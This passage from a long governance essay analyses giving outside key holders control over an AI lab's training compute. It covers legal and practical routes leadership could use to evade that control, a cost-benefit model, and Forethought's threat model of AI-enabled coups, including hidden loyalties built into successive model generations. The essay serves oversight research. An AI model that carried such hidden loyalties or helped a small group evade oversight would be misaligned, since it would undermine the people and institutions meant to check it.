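| 10²⁴ FLOP | A proposed international ban | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | The EU's AI Act | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion |

A frontier lab could afford the last figure, but it would get poor value for the money. Rahman estimates that the scattered machines would produce a model only as good as one a normal data centre could train with about a fifth of the compute. He is also extrapolating a long way from the largest published run of this kind, which used about 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP, and he considers the exact numbers at the top of the range very uncertain.

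A leadership team trying to get round its key holders wouldn't need to scatter its chips so thinly, because it could use a few ordinary sites that the contract had missed. It may matter more to such a lab that some of the new training methods keep a run going when whole groups of machines drop out. If these methods work at the frontier, closing a site with 40% of the chips would probably slow a training run instead of stopping it.

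Rahman, who rates countermeasures separately for private developers and states, considers two the most effective in practice against private developers: a registry of chips that can verify their location, and rewards for whistleblowers. He rates surprise inspections as moderately effective and monitoring of internet traffic as nearly useless. Hidden work spread over many sites needs more builders and technicians than work on one, and any of them might talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. A lab could similarly put money in an account it doesn't control, to reward the first person who shows the holders a cluster that isn't on the register.

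Key holders also have an advantage over a treaty inspector, because they can withhold approval unless the lab gives them access to its leases, chip orders and electricity bills. Hiding several billion dollars of spending on a secret data center from people who audit the lab's accounts is harder than hiding the building from a satellite.

### Cancelling by agreement

The contract between a lab and its holders has to allow changes. Aarne and Petrie expect that countries will have to keep renegotiating the definition of an AI-relevant chip, and a lab would likewise have to keep updating its own definitions. But if the parties can change the contract, they can also end it. A clause forbidding changes wouldn't prevent that, since American courts have long held that the parties can agree to drop it.

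The arrangement therefore binds leadership only while at least one party whose consent is required refuses to release it. Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, a Delaware court opinion about a founder's veto over his company's board, observes that a veto matters only when the board wants to act and the founder disagrees. Likewise, a key holder's veto matters only when leadership wants to act and the key holder disagrees. The rivals and members of the public who relied on the promise have no say in whether leadership is released from it.

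Leadership can usually afford to win the holders over. If a forbidden run is worth $10 billion and the rules let five of seven holders cancel the arrangement, leadership could spend $100 million on each of the five and give up only 5% of its gain. Instead of offering an outright bribe, it could donate to a trust's other work or give an auditor a ten-year contract. The holders might also sincerely come to believe that the old promise had become unwise, after months of hearing so from people they respect.

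Leadership would find it harder to cancel the arrangement if every holder had to agree. If each of seven holders has an 80% chance of eventually agreeing, independently of the others, there is an 85% chance that at least five agree but only a 21% chance that all seven do. The lab could keep the 5-of-7 rule for weekly approvals and require unanimity for anything that weakens the arrangement. But one stubborn or captured holder could then block a change that everyone else thought necessary.

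A notice period gives outsiders time to react. If a cancellation takes effect only after 180 days, leadership can't use it to rescue a 90-day run that the holders have just stopped. However, the parties can waive a notice period as easily as the rest of the contract, unless someone else has to consent or a timer in the hardware enforces it. A lab could avoid some of this difficulty by binding itself for six months and renewing every month, so that at least five months always remained. Everyone would notice the first missed renewal.

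To stop the parties from cancelling in private, the lab could publish the contract and agree that no amendment takes effect until a fixed time after the amendment is published. A company listed on an American stock exchange must generally tell investors within four business days when it ends a material agreement outside its ordinary business, and this contract would probably count as one. That disclosure would reveal a cancellation without preventing it, and an unlisted lab has no such duty.

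The strongest legal remedy is to give somebody outside the contract a right to enforce it. American law lets an intended beneficiary, someone the parties meant to benefit, sue if a party breaks its promise. The parties can usually change the deal until the beneficiary has relied on the promise, accepted it at a party's request or sued to enforce it, but they can also agree in the contract not to change it without the beneficiary's consent. A university or a safety nonprofit could be the beneficiary. A rival lab that had slowed down in reliance on the promise would have an even stronger claim, if the two labs could avoid the antitrust problems.

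A beneficiary like a nonprofit would lose no money when the lab broke its promise, so damages would be close to worthless. The beneficiary would need a court order to stop the run, which a judge could decline to grant. It could also settle with the lab, which is a reason to have several beneficiaries with different sources of income. A charitable trust offers some protection, because its trustees can't simply hand property back to the donor, and a state attorney general can usually take them to court if they try.

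### How much authority a Delaware board can give away

Leadership might prefer to argue that the arrangement was never valid. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(a) of the corporation law puts a company's business under the direction of its board unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. If a board can't train a model without signatures from five outsiders, it has arguably given away some of that authority.

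The leading recent case involves Moelis & Company, an investment bank that signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, the day before its shares began trading. The agreement required his written consent for 18 kinds of decision. In February 2024 Laster, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled that the consent requirements, taken together, violated section 141(a). Under the 1956 test he applied, an arrangement violates the section if it removes directors' duty to use their own best judgement "in a very substantial way". The bank had argued that every contract limits a board. Laster accepted that commercial deals such as an exclusive supply contract or a loan agreement can lawfully do so, but he treated arrangements about who governs the company differently.

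According to Sidley's *A Reminder of Board Primacy* (2024), the court in Moelis looked at whether the parties were insiders, whether the provisions controlled how insiders use corporate power, and whether there was an underlying commercial exchange. A cloud contract clause that lets the provider disconnect a training cluster looks commercial, while a panel of employees with a veto over training runs looks much more like governance. An auditor or a trust could count as either, depending on what else it did for the lab. A veto that applies only to runs forbidden by a published promise is far narrower than the 18 consent requirements in Moelis, but a court might still consider it substantial because training models is so central to a lab's business.

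The state legislature responded in 2024 by adding section 122(18) to the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. Despite section 141(a), a company may now contract with current or prospective stockholders to restrict its actions or to require the approval of "1 or more persons or bodies" before it acts. Employees with shares could presumably sign such a contract as stockholders, and a trust could qualify by buying a single share. The approving body apparently doesn't have to own any shares. But the section doesn't cover a holder who isn't a stockholder and contracts directly with the lab. If the lab appoints holders as its officers or agents, the code expressly keeps their authority subject to section 141(a).

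Under the section, a term is also unenforceable against the company if it contradicts the charter. Leadership might therefore be able to defeat the contract later by persuading stockholders to amend the charter, unless the contract barred leadership from proposing the amendment.

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision against Moelis because the stockholder had sued nine years after the bank disclosed the agreement (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The court held that the terms were voidable rather than void, since the bank could lawfully have put them in its charter. A company can ratify a voidable act, and a challenger can lose the right to attack one by waiting too long. The court didn't decide whether the terms had violated section 141(a).

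Lower courts are still working out the consequences of the *Moelis* ruling. LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive* (2026) describes a 30 June 2026 opinion in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance* that examines the line between void and voidable acts after that ruling. A lab would probably do best to disclose the arrangement fully on the first day. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* stresses that stockholders who want to challenge such terms must do so promptly, so a public arrangement should become harder to attack as it ages.

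Putting the restrictions in the charter itself is safer. The Chancery opinion suggested that a board with the power to issue preferred stock could create a "golden share" carrying special rights. *Chancery Rejects Validity of “New Wave” Stockholder Agreement Terms* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) notes that the terms of such a share form part of the charter, so section 141(a) wouldn't be an obstacle unless they overrode a mandatory rule. A trust could hold a golden share, and the lab would need the trust's consent to amend its promise or remove machines from the scheme. Delaware law generally gives a class of stock its own vote on charter amendments that would harm its rights.

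Physical control shifts the burden of going to court from the holders to leadership. With only a contract, the holders must sue to stop a run that is already under way. If the machines need the holders' signatures, leadership must persuade a judge to order the holders to sign, and the machines stay idle until it succeeds. A judge can still give that order, and holders who defied it would risk fines or jail.

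### Lenders, buyers and bankruptcy

A lender may have a prior claim on the machines. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, has borrowed billions of dollars against its chips. If a borrower defaults, the lender can ordinarily seize and sell the chips, and a lender whose claim came first wouldn't normally have to respect a later promise to the key holders. Office tenants face the same problem when their landlord has a mortgage, and they often solve it by getting the bank to agree in advance to honour the lease. A lab would need a similar agreement from its compute providers' lenders, who would probably charge for it because idle chips are worth less to them.

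A buyer of the whole company takes over its contracts, but would also control the board and the votes needed to amend the charter. A merger can eliminate a golden share if its terms are carelessly drafted. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court let preferred stockholders vote on a merger that would have eliminated their rights, but it relied on charter wording that extended their vote to changes made by merger. A buyer that acquires only the weights and hires the researchers isn't bound unless it agrees to be. Microsoft's offer to employ OpenAI's staff in 2023 shows that a whole lab could conceivably move within days, though OpenAI would have kept its weights. The contract could treat any transfer of weights to uncovered machines as a breach and require any buyer to join the scheme first.

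Bankruptcy could undo more of the arrangement. With a judge's approval, a bankrupt American company can reject a contract under which both sides still have duties to perform. The other side can then claim damages, but key holders who had lost no money would have almost nothing to claim. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), however, the Supreme Court held that rejecting a contract is only a breach and doesn't take back rights the company has already granted. A bankrupt lab might escape its duty to ask for weekly approvals, but a trust that owned the lab's network switches would still own them. The court can also approve a sale of the lab's assets free of other people's interests, so a buyer might get the lab's own chips without any restrictions.

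A bankruptcy filing also bars outsiders from taking control of the company's property. In *Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the city hadn't violated that rule merely by keeping cars it had impounded before their owners went bankrupt. By loose analogy, a holder who keeps withholding a signature may be in a better legal position than one who opens the breakers after the filing, though a judge has other ways to make a holder cooperate. Governments enforcing safety regulations are largely exempt from the bar, which is one advantage of having a regulator among the holders.

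A healthy lab would be unlikely to go bankrupt just to break a promise. But if a lab had commitments like Anthropic's, which total about $270 billion to three cloud companies, it could become insolvent if its holders stopped it for too long. The judge would then have to weigh the promise against the interests of creditors who wanted the chips running.

### Who decides that the promise applies?

Leadership may not need to get round the arrangement if it can deny that the condition for stopping has been met. Researchers have worked much more on detecting violations than on resolving such disputes. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should trigger a response to a violation and how the parties should settle disputes, treating both as a separate line of research.

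Few ideas of safety are precise enough for a chip to enforce, but Aarne and Petrie suggest some rules that might be, such as spending a minimum amount of compute on supervising each deployed model or passing an automated test for deception. These rules leave less to argue about, but a lab can obey them without achieving their purpose, for example by spending the required compute on supervision that catches nothing. A commitment that depends on expert judgement can follow the real danger more closely, but it gives leadership more room to dispute the verdict.

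The lab usually runs the tests, so it can influence the results before anyone disputes them. Karnofsky has described feeling pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models were below its thresholds, which suggests that this can happen without dishonesty. Executives could also avoid a failed result by delaying the test, so the contract could treat a missing or late result as a failure. The contract would also have to name the test and the evaluator, and say how much help the evaluator could give the model, because a model that can't do a task unaided may manage it with better tools.

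Under any procedure, it matters whether a training run continues during a dispute. If it continues and a ruling takes 60 days, leadership can finish a run with up to two months left by disputing the evaluator's finding. But if the run stops, anyone who can start a dispute can delay the lab. One compromise would be to stop the run but keep existing models available to customers, and to give an arbitrator a short deadline. The International Chamber of Commerce offers emergency arbitrators who normally decide within 15 days. A mistaken stop of that length would lengthen a 90-day run by about a sixth.

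Relabelling is harder to see. If a promise covers "training runs", leadership could call the same work fine-tuning or research, or describe one long run as several short ones. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tested whether a monitor could recognise training from physical signals, without seeing the model or its data. The monitor was right 98.2% of the time overall, but only 43 to 87% of the time against some methods of disguising training. The holders could rely less on labels by counting all the compute that goes into a model and its descendants, whatever the lab calls it. SB 53 already counts later fine-tuning towards its compute threshold.

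Leadership could get round the rule more openly by declaring an emergency. A lab would reasonably want an emergency exception, for instance in case it needed a model to defend against an attack. But the exception for less careful competitors in Anthropic's second policy shows how easily a lab could treat the ordinary pressure of a race as an emergency. Time limits don't help if leadership can renew the declaration, since 13 one-week declarations in a row would cover a whole 90-day run. The contract could let leadership use the exception on its own for a few days a year, and require the holders' approval for anything longer and a public announcement each time.

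### Quiet and open overrides

Leadership can attempt some of these routes in secret, while others require a filing, a vote or a public notice.

| Route | Could it stay quiet? | What would expose or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the covered share shrink | Yes, and it may break no rule | A minimum share and a register checked against the lab's bills |
| Training on uncovered or hidden machines | For a while | Staff, landlords, suppliers and auditors |
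| Relabelling a run or postponing a test | Yes | Counting all compute; treating a missing result as a failure |
| Cancelling with the holders' consent | Only if the contract allows secret changes | Publication, notice and beneficiaries who can sue |
| Declaring an emergency | Only if no announcement is required | A yearly limit on days |
| Challenging the contract in court, selling the company or going bankrupt | Hardly | Hearings, filings and stockholder votes |

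The longer leadership tries to hide a forbidden run, the more likely it is to be caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post about verifying international agreements, notes that a cheater who wants to stay hidden has to succeed every time, whereas one who cheats openly can keep trying. Random checks therefore don't have to be very good, as long as they start early. If they have a 20% chance of finding a forbidden run in any given week, the chance of catching it is 59% after four weeks and about 95% after 13.

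None of this would deter leaders who are willing to break the promise openly. They could announce that it was a mistake, send a crew to rewire the network cabinet in full view of the cameras, and argue about the contract afterwards. A charter amendment or a bankruptcy would probably give outsiders weeks or months of warning, but rewiring the cabinet might take only a day. After that, the holders could stop the run only with help from a court, a government, the landlord or the people doing the work.

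## Is it wise to bind a lab this tightly?

Suppose the arrangement works. The holders are honest and well informed, the lab has no spare machines, and nobody can cancel the deal in private. The lab would then keep its promise even if keeping it had become a mistake. Whether that is good depends on how often such promises turn out to be mistakes and how much harm leadership would do if it were free to break them.

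### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

The fullest case against binding commitments is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite that removed Anthropic's pledge to pause. He was writing about a policy that the company could revise, so most of his objections apply more strongly to physical controls that it can't override.

Karnofsky thinks that good triggers are very hard to write in advance. A commitment is meant to make the wrong decision harder later, but if it anticipates the future incorrectly, it makes the right decision harder instead. His example is from May 2025, when Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards against helping novices make chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that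 the risk was high. He calls this uncertain period the "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. A rule that stops a lab whenever it can't show that a model is safe would apply throughout the grey zone, while a rule that requires proof of danger might apply too late.

Even a trigger that looks reasonable can lead a lab to work on the wrong things. Anthropic's promise to secure its weights led it to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks that was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected less exciting security work that would have helped against more kinds of attack. He also warns that people who think a requirement is unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. If a lab's machines stopped whenever a particular measure was missing, its staff would have an even stronger reason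 to put that measure first.

Rigid rules can also distort risk assessments. Under the old policy, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have needed security against state-backed attackers. Leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that security level in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much. Everyone involved in the assessment therefore knew that a bad result could lead to a long delay. Shared control would probably increase the pressure to avoid such a result, because staff who reported one could no longer expect leadership to find a way around it.

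Finally, Karnofsky argues that one lab pausing alone may help less careful rivals. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat the pause as an opportunity. In the politics of early 2026, he expected that a lab that paused to raise the alarm would look deluded, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a lab that gave up its lead might lose much of its influence over the others.

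He thinks a lab could be right to pause alone in some circumstances, but he has very little confidence that anyone could define those circumstances well enough to commit to them now.

Williams and Freund describe three options Anthropic had. It could keep its pledge and really pause, keep the pledge and use its escape clause when the time came, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. Shared control would remove the escape clause, so a lab considering it shouldn't promise to pause unless it would really want to.

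### The replies

One commenter on Karnofsky's post accepted his account of the pressure but drew the opposite conclusion. The commenter argued that if a pause would hurt so much that people feel pushed to find their models safe, the company's ability to govern itself is in serious doubt. Anthropic relieved the pressure by removing the consequence, which also left it free to deploy very unsafe models. The commenter expected the conflict between safety and commercial success to grow as AI becomes more powerful.

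Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance most people feel to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. He didn't think feeling it showed a failure of governance. That conclusion seems hasty. Judges have to step aside from cases involving companies in which they own shares, whether or not anybody is pressuring them, because a stake in the outcome is enough to make their judgement unreliable.

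However, this is a better argument for outside assessment than for an outside switch. A lab could let an independent evaluator run the tests, which would remove much of the distortion without giving the evaluator any power over the machines. But leadership could then ignore the result. Another commenter noticed this weakness in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which requires a comparison of risks and benefits but doesn't require the chief executive and the responsible officer to decide in line with it.

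The commenter who doubted Anthropic's ability to govern itself also thought the grey zone was a reason for more caution, because no company can know it's acting safely if nobody can measure the risk. That is a fair reason to stop when in doubt, but it leaves open what evidence would let the lab start again. Staff or outside enforcers who hadn't settled that question could keep a lab idle for years.

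A promise that a lab abandons under the pressure of a race also gives no protection when people need it. A commenter in the same discussion made this point by comparison with nuclear deterrence, but wasn't sure that even a credible promise would have prevented the race.

The comparison is flawed because a country that promises to retaliate threatens something its enemy fears, whereas a lab that promises to pause may be offering its competitors something they want. The promise can reassure a rival that would also like to slow down but is afraid to do so alone. It can't deter a rival that would happily take the lead, and Karnofsky thinks some would.

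Still, it isn't obvious how much the public loses when a careful lab falls behind. One commenter pointed out that "cautious" describes what a developer does, not a permanent trait. A lab that keeps up with a reckless competitor by moving just as fast is no longer being cautious, so the value of keeping it in front depends on what it would do differently there.

### A model of when binding pays

A simple model helps to locate the disagreement. It ignores all the cases in which leadership would do the same thing whether or not anyone bound it. Let *o* be the chance that leadership, if free, would wrongly override its promise, and *H* the harm that would follow. Let *r* be the chance that the rule would wrongly block a run that ought to continue, and *D* the cost of blocking it. Binding pays when

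*o* × *H* > *r* × *D*.

Suppose *o* is 0.2, *H* is 100, *r* is 0.3 and *D* is 40, all invented numbers. Binding then prevents an expected harm of 20 and causes an expected loss of 12, so it is worthwhile. If *D* is 80 instead, the expected loss is 24 and binding isn't worthwhile. The break-even value of *D* is about 67.

A lab could estimate part of *D* fairly well, because it knows what idle chips cost and roughly how a late model affects revenue. But the larger part may come from what less careful rivals do with the lead, and nobody can measure that.

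The lab could partly test how likely it is that a run would be wrongly blocked. It could count how often a draft rule would have stopped its past models, and rehearse with the holders to see how often they cause false stops. But people would have to agree on which stops were mistakes, and Anthropic's May 2025 decision suggests that they might still disagree long afterwards.

There is almost no evidence for estimating *o*. Labs have revised promises and paused voluntarily, but these cases are few and not very alike. Executives will tend to give themselves a lower number than their critics do. Even an accurate figure for today's executives wouldn't apply to their successors. *H* could be anything from an embarrassing incident to human extinction.

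Even if *H* might be extinction, binding can be the wrong choice, because a rival's careless model could cause the same catastrophe. Leaving out commercial costs, the size of the catastrophe then cancels out, and the answer depends on how much a wrongful override and a wrongful block would each raise its chance. Suppose a wrongful override would raise it by 1 percentage point, and a wrongful block, by putting a careless rival in front, would raise it by 0.4 points. Binding is worthwhile, because 0.2 × 1 is more than 0.3 × 0.4. If a wrongful block would raise the chance by 0.8 points, binding isn't worthwhile.

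A lab that really is more careful than its rivals probably has a low *o* and a high *D*, so binding it does the least good. Binding would do the most good at a reckless lab, which is the least likely to volunteer. A careful lab might still bind itself to reassure others, or because it doesn't trust whoever will run it in five years.

### AI-enabled coups

So far the model has covered only the risk that a lab's leaders make a bad decision about safety. They might also want power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research nonprofit Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. The report is about systems far more capable than those of 2025, ones that would surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

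Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do all their jobs, a leader who controlled the systems would no longer need their cooperation. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, provided each was as efficient as a human brain.

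Forethought worries about three developments. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that is loyal only to its commander. A chief executive who had replaced most of a lab's staff with AI could have that AI build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build the same loyalty into its successor, until armies were using these models. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan and carry out a takeover.

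Forethought considers insiders, especially senior executives, the greatest security threat in a lab, and recommends security that holds even against them. For example, a lab could require several people's permission to use a model without safeguards, and split the development of each model among separate teams. Shared control would apply the same principle to compute. If using a large cluster required five of seven signatures, a chief executive couldn't secretly run a million copies of an unrestricted model on it.

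But the holders would control how much computing takes place, not what goes into a model. Someone could insert a secret loyalty during a training run that the holders had properly approved. Forethought also warns that any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its original rules, and fine-tuning can take very little compute. To catch these problems, several people have to review the code, and auditors have to examine the training data and the finished model. An arrangement that covered only training would not stop executives from keeping a finished model to themselves.

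Who holds the control matters at least as much. Forethought counts heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt such a coup. Giving one government agency the power to stop every lab would make the public safer from a rogue chief executive, but it might also help a rogue president, who could shut down any company that wouldn't cooperate. Forethought prefers contracts that let a company and a government each veto particularly dangerous projects, so that a plotter would need the cooperation of both.

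Holders could also do damage by shutting down essential services. If a country's cyber defences or hospitals ran on a lab's models, a plotter with enough keys could switch those models off during a coup. To avoid this, the arrangement could cover large training runs and large internal uses of a model but exempt services that outsiders already depend on.

Shared control probably makes a coup from inside a lab less likely, as long as those who share it don't all answer to the same person. Forethought argues that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they had a clear opportunity, so even safeguards that a determined leader could remove might prevent most attempts.

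### What holders could demand

A holder who can't direct the machines can still sell permission to use them. In the earlier example of two rival labs, an idle week in the middle of a training run cost $500 million. A person who could halt the run for a week could demand almost that much not to, and the lab would save money by paying. Three holders would have to conspire to do this under a 5-of-7 rule, but any one of them could do it alone if all seven had to sign. Requiring every holder to agree to any change in the promise has the same weakness, because a single holder could demand payment before agreeing to correct an honest mistake in it.

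Anyone who shares control of the compute could ask for something in return for approving its use, though few would ask for cash. Staff might want better contracts, a trust might want donations, and a government might want looser limits on how it uses the models. Anthropic's concessions to the US government during the dispute over Fable 5 may have been sensible, but they show that anyone who can stop a lab can also bargain with it. Outright extortion is a crime, but it would be very hard to prosecute someone for privately hinting that next week's signature might be easier to get if the lab were more generous.

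The lab could reduce the danger by letting holders refuse only when an evaluator had certified a breach, as it might with a rival lab. Holders could serve short terms for fixed pay, with reserves ready to replace them, and the lab could be required to publish anything else they asked for.

These limits bring back Karnofsky's problem with triggers. If holders can refuse only when a precise condition is met, they have little to sell, but the condition may turn out to be the wrong one. Letting them use their own judgement means they can make up for a badly written rule, but they can also sell that judgement. I can't see a design that avoids this trade-off altogether, but limiting how long a refusal lasts makes both kinds of failure less harmful.

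### What investors, customers and governments would accept

Investors would treat a possible halt as a cost. If a lab worth $1 trillion had a 5% chance each year of a halt that cut its value by a fifth, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year. Some investors might accept that in return for a lower risk of disaster or harsher regulation, but most would probably insist on a limit on how long a halt could last.

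Shared control would bind a company that already has other obligations. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that a project keep the flexibility to turn away from rapid development if evidence suggests it can't be done safely. A lab that owes cloud companies hundreds of billions of dollars has already given up some of that flexibility, because it needs revenue from new models to pay them. Shared control would partly offset the pressure to continue that the lab's other contracts create.

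Most customers would mind a delay to a new model less than losing the one they already use. A bank that has built a product on a lab's model would want assurance that holders couldn't switch the model off without warning. If the lab's promise covers models already in use, the lab could offer to move customers to an older model during a halt. Military customers would be harder to satisfy, since they would be very unlikely to let a private trust or a foreign regulator interrupt their systems.

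Governments may care most about whether the arrangement has worked somewhere. Karnofsky's impression from policy discussions is that officials care enormously whether a safety practice is feasible without unduly slowing the industry, and find it much easier to require what companies already do. If one lab ran a modest version for a year without trouble, governments could therefore find it easier to require the arrangement of every lab. A mistaken stop that set a lab back three months might make that harder, and Karnofsky fears this kind of backlash from any burdensome safety measure that achieves little.

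### Milder forms

A commitment with an expiry date limits the damage from a bad rule. If events have a 10% chance of making the rule wrong in each half-year, the chance that it has gone wrong is 19% after one year and 47% after three. Petrie and colleagues suggest something similar for states, which could temporarily guarantee not to build models beyond existing capabilities. But leadership can wait for the date to pass, and that may be just as the models become dangerous. The lab should at least avoid an expiry date in the middle of a training run.

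A lab could instead make a promise that applies only if rivals make the same one. This addresses the worry about losing the lead to someone less careful. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's current policy already works partly this way, since the company will adopt some stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Karnofsky is wary of going further, because a lab knows little about its competitors' safeguards or the models they use internally. If the lab had to stop whenever it lacked evidence about rivals, it might stop when nobody thought it should, but if it could continue in those cases, the promise might never apply.

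A lab's promise could take effect once, say, three named competitors had put their own machines under shared control, just as treaties often take effect once a certain number of countries have ratified them. Checking whether rivals had signed up would be easier than checking whether they were behaving well. A lab with a clear lead could also promise to pause for no longer than the lead lasts. If it were four months ahead, a three-month pause would still leave it in front, though it would have to estimate its lead correctly.

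Limiting shared control to the largest training runs would leave customers and small experiments unaffected. Oliver Habryka, the critic of Anthropic's old pledge, noted in the discussion of Karnofsky's post that thresholds based on compute don't need a complicated system of tests. Karnofsky replied that he had seen roughly no political appetite for limits on the size of training runs, but a lab could adopt one without waiting for a law. However, the holders would have no control over dangerous work that needs little compute.

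Holders could also check only whether the lab had followed set procedures, and leave the judgement to others. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals, or a board vote before it deploys a model above some level of capability. A holder could refuse to sign until the board had voted. This check takes no technical expertise and leaves little room for extortion, but it would not restrain a board that wanted to deploy the model.

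The most promising change is probably to let holders delay a run but not veto it. They could stop it for 30 days and publish their reasons, after which leadership could continue. At $500 million a week, a mistaken delay would cost the lab about $2.1 billion. That is a large loss, but it has a known limit, which also caps how much a holder could extort.

To compare the two in the earlier model, suppose that a delay prevents only half of wrongful overrides, because leadership backs down or outsiders intervene, and that a mistaken delay costs 10. These are the expected gains minus the expected costs:

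| | If an open-ended block costs 40 | If an open-ended block costs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 20 − 12 = 8 | 20 − 24 = −4 |
| Delay | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

On these invented numbers, the delay is almost as good as the veto when blocking does little harm and much better when blocking does a lot. That is a considerable advantage, since nobody knows how much harm blocking would really do. The delay is still worthwhile as long as it prevents more than 15% of wrongful overrides.

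But the delay helps little if nobody can use the time. A regulator would need the power to act within the 30 days, or the lab's staff and customers would need to care enough to change leadership's mind. If leadership has already decided to accept the publicity, it will wait a month and carry on. A lab that thinks this is likely has a reason to prefer a veto to a delay, at least for the few runs it considers most dangerous.
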